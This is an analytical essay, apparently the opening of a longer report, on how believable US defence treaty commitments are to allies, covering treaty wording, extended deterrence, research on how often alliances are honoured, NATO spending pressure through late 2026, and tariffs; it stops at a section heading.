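# Doubts about US security commitments, and whether allies would still give up frontier AI in return for protection

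## What a US security commitment promises and when it is believed

A US security commitment, or guarantee, is a promise by the United States to help defend another country if it is attacked. Most of these promises are in treaties signed in the first fifteen years after the Second World War. They cover the 31 other members of NATO and a handful of countries across the Pacific, chiefly Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, counted more than 60 countries with an American defence pact, home to a quarter of the world's people. The count passes 60 only if it includes the Latin American signatories of the 1947 Rio Treaty, which has few of the bases and joint war plans that support the US commitments in Europe and East Asia.

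Since 2025, disputes with the second Trump administration over military spending, tariffs and loyalty have led many allies to doubt that American help would come. One idea for controlling the most capable AI models ("frontier AI") is that American allies leave their development to others and get either American protection or secure access to American AI in return. An obvious objection is that a country would not give up frontier AI for a promise it no longer believes. Whether that objection holds depends partly on what the United States has promised, which is less than many people suppose, and on why allies believed it.

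### What the treaties oblige the United States to do

The best-known clause is Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, signed in 1949. The parties agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each must assist the party attacked at once with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Each member therefore decides how to help, and on a literal reading it could meet the obligation by sending ammunition rather than troops. Under Article 11, the parties carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes. In the United States, this leaves a role for Congress, which has the power to declare war.

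According to *NATO's Response to Aggression*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank on European security, American negotiators worded the North Atlantic Treaty so that no aggressive European move could drag the United States into a war, and so that it would not have to defend Europe's colonies. This is why Article 6 limits the area the treaty covers, which stops at the Tropic of Cancer.

The Pacific treaties promise less. The ANZUS treaty with Australia and New Zealand (Australian Department of External Affairs, 1952) has the typical wording. Each party accepts that an armed attack on another in the Pacific would endanger its own safety, and says that it would "act to meet the common danger", as far as its own constitution allows. The treaty does not treat an attack on one party as an attack on all, mention the use of armed force in response, or require the parties to act at once. Article III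 of the 1953 treaty with South Korea and Article V of the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960) with Japan use almost the same formula. Unlike the others, though, the treaty with Japan covers only attacks in territory under Japanese administration, so Japan has no obligation to act if Guam or California is attacked. Instead, Article VI gives the United States the use of bases in Japan.

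| Treaty | Where the attack must fall | What each party promises | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1949 | Europe, North America and the Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer | To assist with the action "it deems necessary" | One year's notice |
| ANZUS, 1951 | The Pacific, including forces, ships and aircraft there | To "act to meet the common danger" | One year's notice to leave the treaty's council |
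| South Korea, 1953 | Territory in the Pacific area under either party's control | To "act to meet the common danger" | One year's notice |
| Japan, 1960 | Territory under Japanese administration | To "act to meet the common danger" | One year's notice |

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, notes that nearly all US bilateral defence treaties use this formula. The treaties set no deadline for acting and don't specify the manner or scale of action. Storm attributes this looseness to President Eisenhower, who wanted to avoid constricting commitments after the Korean War. That can't fully explain it, since the formula was already in ANZUS, which Truman's government signed in 1951.

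It is unclear how much a treaty's wording matters. South Korea's treaty is one of the more weakly worded, but few people would rank its guarantee below New Zealand's, because South Korea has a joint military command with the United States and hosts tens of thousands of American troops. The United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986, after New Zealand turned away ships that might carry nuclear weapons, though no country left the treaty. Since December 2023, US law has barred a president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. However, no law can force a president to send troops, and the treaties don't require it.

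### Extended deterrence and its basic difficulty

If these clauses work, they do so mostly in peacetime, by deterring attacks. A state deters an attack on itself by threatening to retaliate. In extended deterrence, it threatens to retaliate for an attack on another state, with nuclear weapons if necessary, which is why people call this protection a nuclear umbrella.

Such a threat is hard to believe because the stakes are existential for the protected state, and probably for the attacker, but not for the guarantor (Van Hooft 2026, *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*). The United States lies an ocean away from both its allies and its adversaries, and could avoid nuclear retaliation by staying out. This was less of a worry in the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union had little means of hitting American cities. The Sputnik launch of 1957 showed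 that it would soon have the missiles. From then on, a president who kept the promise to defend London or Paris might lose New York.

Narang (2014), in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, says Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons as NATO members because they doubted the US commitment. This explanation fits France better than Britain, whose government decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO was founded.

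According to van Hooft, American governments tried three kinds of remedy. They stationed troops on allied soil, so that any large attack would kill Americans and involve the United States from the first day. They built up options between doing nothing and all-out nuclear war, including superior conventional forces and short-range nuclear weapons. They also pursued missile defences and plans to destroy enemy weapons before launch, to limit the damage an enemy could do to the United States itself. These measures make intervention less dangerous for the United States or harder to avoid, but they don't make Seoul matter as much to Americans as it does to Koreans. Van Hooft adds that the troops may have worked too well as a signal, because allies came to see any shift of American forces to another region as the start of a withdrawal.

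Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, later remarked that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, while reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five. Simple arithmetic shows how both numbers can be right. Let *p* be the chance that the protector fights. An attacker gains *G* if the protector stays out and loses *L* if it fights, so attacking pays only when (1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the attacker's loss from a war with the United States, *L*, is nineteen times *G*, any *p* above 5 per cent deters.

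The ally's calculation is different. It would lose *D* if it were attacked and abandoned, and would spend *C* to provide for its own defence. If an attack were certain, relying on the United States would be better only if (1 − *p*)*D* were less than *C*, which means *p* would have to exceed 1 − *C*/*D*. If *D* is twenty times *C*, that threshold is 95 per cent. An attack is never certain, and the threshold falls as the risk of one falls. With a one-in-ten chance of attack, the same ally would do better to rely on the United States at any *p* above 50 per cent.

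The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out a lot. For example, the attacker and the ally may estimate *p* very differently. But the calculation shows that confidence can fall a long way without inviting an attack and still change what an ally thinks it has to do for itself.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) gave the two standing fears in an alliance the names still used today, abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment is an ally's failure to help when help is due, which can range from renouncing the treaty to sending too little help too late. Entrapment is being dragged into a war over an ally's interests that one doesn't share.

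The dilemma is that reducing the risk of abandonment raises the risk of entrapment, or being drawn into an ally's conflicts, and vice versa. A state that fears abandonment will draw closer to its ally and back it in disputes, which makes it more likely to be drawn into them. A protector faces the same dilemma. In 1953 South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to resume the war and unify the country by force. When the US Senate consented to the Korean treaty, it attached an understanding that the United States had to help only against an external armed attack, so the treaty would not oblige it to help if Rhee attacked the North. Some of the vagueness that allies now read as a sign that they may be abandoned was originally meant to protect against entrapment.

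Snyder thought allies feared abandonment less in a world of two superpowers, because each superpower had its own reasons to keep its allies from falling under the other's control. Even then, according to van Hooft, Europeans swung between fearing that the United States would desert them and fearing that it would fight a nuclear war confined to Europe. The reassurance Snyder described also depended on the Soviet Union. Today's Russia has a far smaller economy than Europe's, so the American interest in defending Europe is less obvious than it was, whoever is president.

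### What makes the promise believable

Because the treaty text settles so little, allies and adversaries must judge the promise by other things. The most basic is whether the United States can win the war in question, or at least make it ruinous for the attacker. China's growing nuclear arsenal has made that harder to take for granted, since American planners now face two large nuclear rivals at once. Van Hooft nonetheless holds that allies care less about how many warheads the United States has than about its political commitment.

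The harder question is therefore whether the protector has an interest in fighting. A promise is easy to believe when the protector would want to fight even without a treaty. That interest depends partly on geography, trade and the strength of the common enemy, which change over decades while the treaty stays the same.

When the US interest in defending an ally is in doubt, the classic way to make the commitment more believable is to station troops in the ally's country. Keeping them there costs money every year, and a president would find their deaths hard to ignore, though how hard is disputed. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that small detachments deter little, because they are too weak to stop an invasion and a government that doesn't want a war can accept the loss of a few hundred soldiers without starting one. They argued that effective deterrence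 requires a force large enough to affect the fighting.

In 1997, James Fearon distinguished signals that sink costs, such as building a base, from signals that tie hands, such as a declaration that would embarrass a leader who went back on it. A treaty vote in the Senate ties hands, and so does a president repeating the promise on camera. This works only if people at home are ready to punish a leader who breaks the promise. A president who has campaigned against the alliance, or whose voters don't care about it, is much less constrained.

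Nobody can observe how safe a government feels, so Narang studied how states behaved, using data on defence pacts between 1950 and 2001 in which a nuclear power protected a non-nuclear state. Where the treaty was more precise about when it applied and set up more military arrangements, the protected state tended to spend less on defence and was less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Costly, detailed arrangements may reassure allies, but it may also be that close allies write detailed treaties and would have trusted each other anyway. A correlation cannot separate these explanations. On this evidence, low defence spending by allies is partly a sign that the guarantee works, which is awkward for Washington.

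### Whether past conduct matters

The last factor in whether a commitment is believed is reputation, which is also the one scholars argue about most. American presidents have usually assumed that if the United States fails one ally, all of them will stop trusting it. Lyndon Johnson defended the Vietnam War on those grounds.

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) challenged the idea that states build or lose a reputation for resolve through their past conduct. Mercer drew on psychology and the crises before the First World War to argue that people tend to explain conduct they dislike by the other side's character, and conduct they like by its circumstances. An ally that stands firm therefore earns little credit for resolve, and an enemy that backs down does not come to be seen as weak, because observers attribute both actions to circumstances. Daryl Press reached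 a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), using records of what leaders said to one another in the crises of the 1930s and in those over Berlin and Cuba. Press found that leaders weighed the other side's current power and interests, and seldom reasoned from whether it had kept its word before.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that the sceptics had looked at crises, and that by the time a crisis breaks out, a state's reputation may already have affected whether anyone dared to challenge it. They compared states' past disputes with the challenges they met later, and found that states which had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. This is probably the stronger evidence on whether reputation exists at all, since it covers many more cases and includes years without a crisis. But it concerns enemies, so we can learn rather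 little from it about what allies conclude.

The evidence is thinner for allies. An essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs makes the conventional argument that breaking an alliance damages a state's reputation and makes later alliances harder to join, so states mostly keep their word. Douglas Gibler's 2008 statistical work, which the paper *Previous commitments & future promises* summarises, is broadly consistent with this, but it found that *leaders* who had broken agreements were less likely to form alliances afterwards. If the bad reputation belongs to the leader, the next US president may not inherit it.

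Iain Henry's *What Allies Want* (2020) disputes the usual assumption that allies want the United States to be loyal to all its other allies. It examines the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, when Communist China shelled small islands that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held just off the Chinese coast. Several of America's other Pacific allies did not want Washington to stand by Chiang at any price, because they feared a war over islands that meant nothing to them. Henry concludes that allies want a patron that is reliable for them, one that threatens them with neither abandonment nor entrapment, and that this depends on how well its interests match their own. Henry's later book, *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, adds that allies who fear escalation more than the consequences of abandonment may welcome and even praise disloyalty to another ally. Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel have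 also questioned the idea that weaker allies value a patron's wars elsewhere as proof of its resolve, in an article that Henke (2019) reviewed as important research.

The dispute is narrower than it looks when applied to the present doubts. Mercer and Press argue that an ally learns little from seeing its protector let down another country, but neither denies that it will notice when the protector says it is not worth defending. Press treats the protector's present interest as half of credibility, and a president who belittles an alliance or threatens an ally's territory gives allies information about that interest. If Henry is right, allies will also probably draw different lessons from the same event. If the United States abandoned Ukraine, for example, Estonia would be alarmed, but Australia might stay calm, or even be relieved if the decision freed American forces for the Pacific.

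### How often allies have kept their word in war

Since 1980, political scientists have counted how often allies honor their commitments, and their estimates range from about a quarter of the time to three-quarters.

To measure whether states keep their alliance commitments, researchers take a list of wars, find the countries in them that had allies, and check whether the allies joined in. In early studies, Alan Sabrosky found that states honoured their alliances in 27 per cent of cases, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King found 23 per cent. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell pointed out that these counts were unfair to allies whose treaties didn't require them to fight. Many treaties bind a state only to consult or to stay neutral, and many apply only to certain enemies or regions. When they counted only wars that triggered a treaty's terms, and checked whether the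 ally did what it had promised, the rate rose to 74.5 per cent.

Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann then extended the method to 2003, and the estimated rate fell again. Storm reports that they found states kept half of all commitments and 41 per cent of defence pacts, and only about 14 per cent after 1945. The newest estimate comes from Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Leeds, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025). Using updated data and several alternative coding rules, they estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of their commitments over two hundred years. They too find a lower rate after 1945, especially among alliances with many members, and attribute the drop to a small number of closely related cases.

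| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Allies that joined the war, whatever the treaty required | 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | Commitments whose specific terms the war triggered | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, over a longer period | 50%; defence pacts 41%; after 1945 about 14% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | Two centuries | Alliances that a war invoked, with updated data | About two-thirds |

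In the list of post-1945 cases that Storm reprints, seven of the failures involve the Arab League. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 accounts for three more, because the Soviet Union was attacking its own treaty partner. NATO does not appear in the list. The coders included only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths in a year, which excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only occasion on which NATO has invoked Article 5.

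Storm found five occasions between 1945 and 2003 when a war called for the United States to honour a defence commitment, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code all five as violations. However, two of the five come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, in which the United States had treaty obligations to both sides and could not have fought for one without fighting the other. A third is Pakistan's 1971 war with India, and the other two are the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s.

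In the second of these, in 1958, China fired more than 470,000 shells at the Kinmen islands in six weeks. The United States sent howitzers and gave Taiwan's pilots Sidewinder missiles, which they used to beat China's Soviet-built fighters. American forces also escorted Taiwanese supply boats, and planners prepared for possible nuclear strikes. Taiwan kept the islands. This counts as a broken promise, though most Taiwanese officers would not have seen it as abandonment. An ally gets credit only for entering the war, and the threshold for entering is 1,000 troops or 100 battle deaths.

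Even a perfect coding scheme would leave a deeper problem, because attackers choose which alliances to test. Suppose there are 100 alliances, of which 80 are firm, with a 95 per cent chance that the ally would fight, and 20 are shaky, with a 20 per cent chance. If all 100 were tested, allies would keep 80 promises on average. But if attackers challenge only 4 of the firm alliances and 12 of the shaky ones, the expected number of promises kept is 6.2 out of 16, and a researcher who counts wars will report a reliability of 39 per cent. The best guarantees never enter the data, because nobody challenges them. Storm's figures are consistent with this: 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945 were tested by war, compared with only 19 per cent of those active afterwards.

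The bias may run in both directions. In *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, Jesse Johnson and Scott Wolford confirm that unreliable alliances are the most likely to be challenged, but also find that these disputes are the least likely to escalate. A country that expects no help may give in before fighting starts, and then its ally's unreliability also goes unrecorded. So an ally of the United States can't infer its own chances from any of these percentages.

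Data on past alliances give some idea of when promises break. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds examined the failures among commitments made between 1816 and 1944. The strong predictors of failure were changes since the signing, either in the power of the states concerned or in how they made policy. Major powers broke their word more often than minor ones, and non-democracies more often than democracies, which Leeds attributes to the milder consequences they face. Douglas Gibler and Mark Nieman dispute the finding about democracy in IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attributing reliability to the strategic setting and opportunities to renege. If they are right, American democracy should give allies little reassurance. Even if Leeds is right that democracy helps, the United States is also a major power, and its allies have to ask how much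 its interests and its way of making foreign policy have changed since it signed the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949.

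## Pressure on allies to spend more on defence

Almost every American administration since 1949 has wanted its allies to pay more of the cost of common defence. In 1971 the Senate voted 61 to 36 against a proposal by Mike Mansfield, its majority leader, to bring home half the American troops in Europe. In 2011 Robert Gates, the outgoing defence secretary, warned an audience in Brussels that Congress would lose patience with allies who would not pay for their own defence. Trump went further, saying that the United States might not defend an ally that spent too little.

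### Why allies underspend and why patrons threaten

The standard explanation for low allied spending comes from *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), by the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, which treats deterrence as a shared good. If American missiles deter an attack on Western Europe, they protect Belgium whether or not Belgium helped pay for them, and protecting Belgium leaves no less protection for Denmark. Each government buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country, and ignores its value to the other allies.

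Suppose another unit of defence costs 1, and is worth 100/*T* to a large patron and 40/*T* to a small ally, where *T* is the number of units the alliance already has. The patron buys until *T* reaches 100. Another unit is then worth only 0.4 to the ally, so the ally buys nothing. But a unit is worth 140/*T* to the two of them together, so the best total for them jointly is 140. The alliance has too little defence and the patron pays for all of it, though neither has cheated the other. Olson and Zeckhauser found a milder version of this in NATO's figures for 1964, when members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of them on defence.

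The theory fits nuclear forces better than conventional ones. A brigade in Bavaria does little to protect Norway, so a country that wants ground forces on its own border has to pay for them or persuade someone to send them. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the link between a member's size and its defence burden had weakened after the late 1960s, once NATO's strategy relied more on conventional forces. Today the link has nearly reversed, since the three Baltic states, which are small and border Russia, are among the members that spend the largest share of their income on defence.

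*The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023), by the political scientist Brian Blankenship, examines how a patron can deal with free-riding by its allies. Reassuring allies encourages them to leave the spending to the patron. Threatening to abandon them pushes them to spend more, because it turns protection from a good that everyone enjoys into one the patron can withhold. But an ally with strong forces of its own needs the patron less and can more easily refuse what the patron wants on other matters, so the patron has to trade savings against influence. In Blankenship's account, this is why Washington pressed some of its Cold War allies hard but barely pressed those with enough people and industry to become independent powers. Blankenship thinks a patron can ease the dilemma by pairing threats of abandonment with assurances of protection, so that allies expect help if they contribute.

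### From 2 per cent to 5 per cent

In September 2014, months after Russia seized Crimea, NATO's leaders promised to "aim to move towards" spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence by 2024. Three members were spending that much at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

The target covers what each country spends on its own forces. None of the money goes to the United States, and members' joint budgets come to about 0.3 per cent of allied defence spending. Trump has nonetheless talked for years as if allies were behind on their dues. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), he warned the other members in 2017 that he was prepared to leave the alliance over the issue.

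Trump made the best-known version of the threat in February 2024, when he was a candidate. At a rally in South Carolina, he said he had told the leader of a large NATO country that the United States would not protect it from Russia if it had not paid, and that he would encourage the Russians to do "whatever the hell they want". Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, replied that any suggestion that allies would not defend each other undermined the security of all of them, including the United States. According to a March 2025 Reuters report cited by the Congressional Research Service, Trump repeated the threat as president, saying that the United States would not defend members that did not pay.

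At their summit in The Hague that June, the allies agreed to raise the target to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. This comprises 3.5 per cent for core defence, mostly troops, weapons and operations, and 1.5 per cent for related spending such as roads, ports and the arms industry. Aid to Ukraine's defence counts towards the total. Governments must submit annual plans that show "a credible, gradual path", according to the summit declaration as quoted by Parapolitika, and will review the target in 2029. Related spending is so broadly defined that Italian politicians soon suggested counting a bridge to Sicily, so the core figure is the more demanding part of the pledge. It is also close to US spending, which Fortune (2025), using NATO's data, put at just under 3.5 per cent in 2024.

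Spain endorsed the goal but said it could meet NATO's military requirements for less. When a reporter asked Trump on his way to the summit whether he was committed to Article 5, he answered that it "depends on your definition". The next day he and the other leaders issued a declaration that called their commitment to collective defence "ironclad", according to Ukrinform's *NATO reaffirms Article 5 commitment*.

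### What allies now spend

NATO estimated in March 2026 that every member except Iceland, which has no armed forces, had reached 2 per cent of GDP in 2025. Figures collected by the Congressional Research Service in July 2026 show that members differ much more on the new target.

| Members | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Already above 3.5% on core defence |
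| Germany | Budget doubled since 2022, to about $120 billion; plans to reach 3.5% in 2029 |
| Spain, Italy, United Kingdom | No plan in place to meet the new target |
| Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovenia | May fall back below 2% in 2026 |

The Fiscal Times' *Trump Again Stirs Up Tensions with NATO Allies* (2026) reported that five members expected to reach the full 5 per cent during 2026, nine years early.

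Officials most often cite a $139 billion increase in defence spending by European allies and Canada between 2024 and 2025. Mark Rutte, who succeeded Stoltenberg, describes it as a 20 per cent increase. The two figures don't match, because these countries spent roughly $500 billion in 2024, and 20 per cent of that is about $100 billion. The Fiscal Times gave the increase as 19 per cent, or $90 billion. The percentages and the smaller sum are probably adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, while the $139 billion is not and so looks larger because the dollar lost value in 2025. Growth of about a fifth in one year is still very fast for countries at peace.

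### The Ankara summit

The allies next met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. Luke Coffey of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called the meeting the "first report card" on the pledge (Kim, 2026, *Trump won spending promises from NATO allies last year*). Matt Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, said the administration expected allies to get on the path to 5 per cent immediately, although the agreed deadline was nine years away.

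In the months before, the administration had floated several penalties for allies that fell short. The most radical was a "pay-to-play" rule, described in Ukrainska Pravda's *The Telegraph* (2026), a summary of the British newspaper's reporting from March. Members spending less than 5 per cent of GDP on defence, which was nearly all of them, would have lost their vote on enlargement, joint missions and even the use of Article 5. American officials never formally proposed the rule at NATO headquarters, and the countries it targeted could have blocked it because NATO decides by consensus.

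In June Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and suggested that the outcome would depend partly on whether allies met their spending targets. He also confirmed that the United States would commit fewer forces to NATO's plans for responding to an attack. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the cuts to those commitments could halve the number of strategic bombers and remove a third of the fighter jets and all of the submarines. On the eve of the summit, the Washington Examiner's *Trump heads to NATO summit weighing penalties on allies* listed tariffs, troop withdrawals and public shaming as possible penalties. The officials it quoted left any decision to Trump.

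By then Trump was judging allies on more than their spending. Oduah's *Trump threatens to not help NATO countries if asked* (2026) reported that on 22 June he said he could refuse to help NATO countries because they had not supported the American military operation in Iran. On 2 July, in a post quoted by Ventura (2026), he called it "ridiculous" to keep up the current level of American support when the relationship was "not reciprocal". PBS's *NATO chief faces challenge at summit as Trump demands loyalty* (2026), an Associated Press report, observed that the demands on allies kept changing, as they had settled the argument about money at The Hague and now faced a new one about loyalty.

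NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* included none of the penalties. In it, leaders reaffirmed an "ironclad" commitment to Article 5, welcomed the $139 billion increase and announced more than $50 billion in new arms purchases. They said they were delivering on the commitment made at The Hague, but didn't repeat the 5 per cent figure or mention any consequence for missing it. When asked before the summit about members without a clear plan, Rutte said only "we have ways to do that", according to PBS's *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets*.

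Most European governments were relieved after the Ankara summit. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, judged that their main unspoken aim had been to avoid a public argument with the United States, and that they had succeeded. Trump arrived angry about Iran, but by the end he spoke of the "tremendous love" among the leaders.

### The new division of labour

The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 gave priority to defending the American homeland and deterring China. The Pentagon wanted the extra money to help Europe take "primary responsibility for its own conventional defense", with "critical but more limited" American support. It considered this realistic because NATO's European members are far richer and more populous than Russia, which the strategy called a "persistent but manageable" threat to the alliance's eastern members. Rutte is more worried,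 and has warned that Russia could be ready to use force against NATO by 2030.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, presented the plan to NATO's defence ministers in February 2026 as "NATO 3.0". He said that the United States would continue to provide extended nuclear deterrence and some conventional forces. It would therefore keep the nuclear guarantee, which has always been the hardest part of its commitment to believe, but reduce the forces in Europe that successive governments used to make that guarantee more believable. Colby argues that a Europe able to stop a Russian invasion by itself would seldom need the nuclear threat. That argument is reasonable once Europe has the forces, but Liana Fix of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Kim quotes, said that most European countries were still far from being able to defend themselves without the United States.

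The strategy also presents the 5 per cent agreed at The Hague as a standard for allies everywhere. In the spring of 2025, before the Hague summit and the strategy, the administration had begun pressing its Pacific allies to spend more. In Singapore that May, Hegseth asked Australia to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP as soon as possible. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, replied that Australia would decide what capabilities it needed and then pay for them. Australia's plans at the time would have raised spending from about 2 per cent to less than 2.5 per cent by 2034.

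Japan had planned since 2022 to raise defence spending to 2 per cent of GDP by the 2027 fiscal year. In March 2025 Colby told the Senate that Japan should spend at least 3 per cent. The Financial Times reported in June that Colby had since raised the request to 3.5 per cent, and that Tokyo had called off a planned meeting of US and Japanese foreign and defence ministers. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, had already said that Japan would decide its own defence budget. Under his successor, Sanae Takaichi, Japan brought the 2 per cent target forward by two years.

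South Korea went furthest. In a joint fact sheet published in November 2025, its government said it planned to raise defence spending from about 2.3 per cent of GDP to 3.5 per cent as soon as possible. It also promised to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and provide $33 billion in support for US forces in the country. Two months later, the National Defense Strategy described South Korea as capable of taking primary responsibility for deterring North Korea, again with "critical but more limited" American support. A smaller American role, after South Korea had agreed to pay more, could be seen as a reward or a warning, depending on how confident one is in South Korea's army, which is large and well equipped but has no nuclear weapons.

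Germany and Japan are the allies with the greatest potential to become independent military powers, so on Blankenship's account Washington should be careful about pushing them to spend more on defence. But it is now pushing both hard. The administration seems to have decided that, because it needs to deter China, saving American resources matters more than keeping allies dependent.

### The statements of November and December 2026

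On 25 November 2026 Rutte met Trump at Trump's Mar-a-Lago resort in Florida, and they issued a joint statement about the war in Ukraine, the conflict in Iran and defence spending. In the version that Trump (2026) posted the next morning, they praised the "record setting achievements" of the summits in The Hague and Ankara and did not mention Article 5. Trump said that more than 20 arms factories were under construction in the United States and that allies would benefit once American stocks were full.

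The joint statement also existed in two versions. The White House text, quoted by Quell (2026) in *Trump and Rutte call on Russia to not escalate war in Ukraine*, stressed the importance of Russia avoiding any action that might expand the war. Trump's post some hours later said the same of "Russia and Ukraine", which put the invaded country on the same footing as the invader. For governments on Russia's border, that change may matter more than the omission of Article 5, which joint statements often leave out.

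A week later a reporter asked Trump whether the United States was ready to defend its allies under Article 5. *Трамп не стал давать гарантий защиты НАТО* (2026), a wire report from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, led with the fact that he had given no guarantee. Zakharova (2026) gives more of the exchange in *Трамп не дал прямого ответа на вопрос о готовности защищать страны НАТО*, a report for Russian state television's news site. Trump replied that the allies knew what they had to do and that NATO was now a completely different organisation. He then said that they used to spend too little but had raised their spending to 5 per cent of GDP after he intervened.

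The Ukrainian agency UNN's *Чи вступлять США у війну з рф у разі нападу* (2026) also reported that Trump did not say whether the United States would apply Article 5 and turned to spending instead, so the account does not rest only on Russian state media, which have an interest in making NATO look weak. Trump avoided the question but did not refuse to defend the allies, and he has given both kinder and harsher answers. His evasion is notable because he also said the allies had done what he asked, although they have only promised to do it by 2035 and most are far from 5 per cent. In February 2024 his condition for American protection was payment, and by December 2026 he considered that condition met but still would not say that the protection was certain.

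### Did the threats strengthen the alliance?

Defenders of the policy argue that threats worked after decades of polite requests had failed. Rutte agrees, at least in public. In June 2026 he brought charts to the Oval Office showing the extra money that allies had committed since 2017, which he called "The Trump Trillion". Some of Trump's critics concede much of the point. In *NATO 3.0*, Taussig (2026), who directs the Atlantic Council's work on transatlantic security, considers the policy a significant step forward in driving European spending. If the result is more air defence and ammunition in Europe, the alliance is better able to fight, regardless of how anyone felt about the pressure.

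It is harder to say how much of the increase came from the threats, because Russia invaded Ukraine in the middle of it. Fewer than ten members spent 2 per cent of GDP on defence in 2021, and 23 did by June 2025, before the pledge at The Hague. Most of those countries reached 2 per cent after the invasion, while Joe Biden was president and repeatedly reassuring allies. The largest increases have been in countries close to Russia, which had the most reason to spend anyway. But the last countries to reach 2 per cent included Spain, Belgium and Canada, which are far from the front and had missed the target for a decade. American pressure best explains their increases, and probably the jump to 5 per cent, which no government had proposed before Trump did.

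Even if the threats caused most of the increase, higher spending doesn't show that allies trust the United States as much as before. In the earlier example, another unit of defence is worth 40/*T* to the ally, which spends nothing while it counts on all 100 of the patron's units. If threats lead it to count on only 20, another unit is worth 2 to it and costs 1, so it buys 20 of its own, which brings the total it counts on to 40. Its spending has risen from 0 to 20, but it now thinks it has 40 units of protection instead of 100. Here, the threats raise spending only because they lower the ally's confidence in the patron.

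A defender of the policy can accept all of this and reply that peace depends on what the enemy believes. If Russia still expects the United States to fight, it faces the patron's 100 units plus the ally's new 20. Olson and Zeckhauser wrote in 1966 that a loss of unity among allies need not make an alliance less effective, since each would then have more reason to provide for itself. Denis Healey's remark that reassuring allies takes far more credibility than deterring Russia also supports this argument, since it implies a wide range of credibility that is low enough to make allies arm but high enough to prevent an attack. The weakness of the argument is that Russia hears what the allies hear, and its news agencies reported the December answer within hours. Nobody in Washington can know how close credibility is to the level at which deterrence fails.

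Allies' purchases are better evidence of their motives than the amount they spend. A government that hopes to keep American protection will spend in ways that please Washington. RUSI's *NATO's Eastern Allies Plan to Cut US Base Costs to Placate Trump* (2026) notes that several eastern members planned to reduce what the United States pays for its bases on their territory, and warns that allies might start competing for favour. A government that expects to lose American protection will buy what it needs to fight without the United States, and may prefer weapons that Washington can't switch off or withhold. Allies are doing both. Whitaker said that roughly half of the $139 billion went on American-made equipment.

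The policy is weakest on assurance. A threat changes an ally's behaviour most reliably when the ally believes that complying will remove the danger, and Germany's experience suggests that it will not. Germany doubled its defence budget, and Whitaker praised it as on track. In April 2026 its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, criticised American negotiations with Iran. Trump then said he was considering withdrawing troops from Germany, and on 1 May Hegseth announced that about 5,000 would leave. The Republican chairs of the armed services committees in Congress objected that Germany had "stepped up" as Trump had asked. Taussig, who supports the spending drive, attributes a crisis of confidence in American leadership to policies such as uncoordinated troop cuts, the demand for Greenland and threats to leave NATO, rather than to the request for money. The administration could have made the same request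 while telling allies plainly that it would defend those who met it, as Blankenship recommended, but on 2 December Trump declined to give that assurance.

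## Tariffs on treaty allies

While Trump pressed allies to spend more on defence, he was also taxing the goods they sell to the United States. No American defence treaty sets a tariff rate, but the diplomats who wrote the treaties saw a connection between trade and defence. In Article 2 of the North Atlantic Treaty, members promise that they "will seek to eliminate conflict in their international economic policies", and the 1960 treaty with Japan repeats the phrase. The political scientist Joanne Gowa explained this connection in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes both partners richer, and a richer country can afford a stronger army, so trade with an ally adds to the common defence while trade with an enemy adds to the threat.

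Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for both customers and protection. If a president uses their need for the American market to extract money from them, they have reason to wonder whether he will use their need for protection in the same way. They can worry about this even if the tariff costs them little. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that Americans bore about 90 per cent of the economic burden of the 2025 tariffs, as Almazora (2026) notes in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*.

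### The 2025 tariffs and the deals that followed

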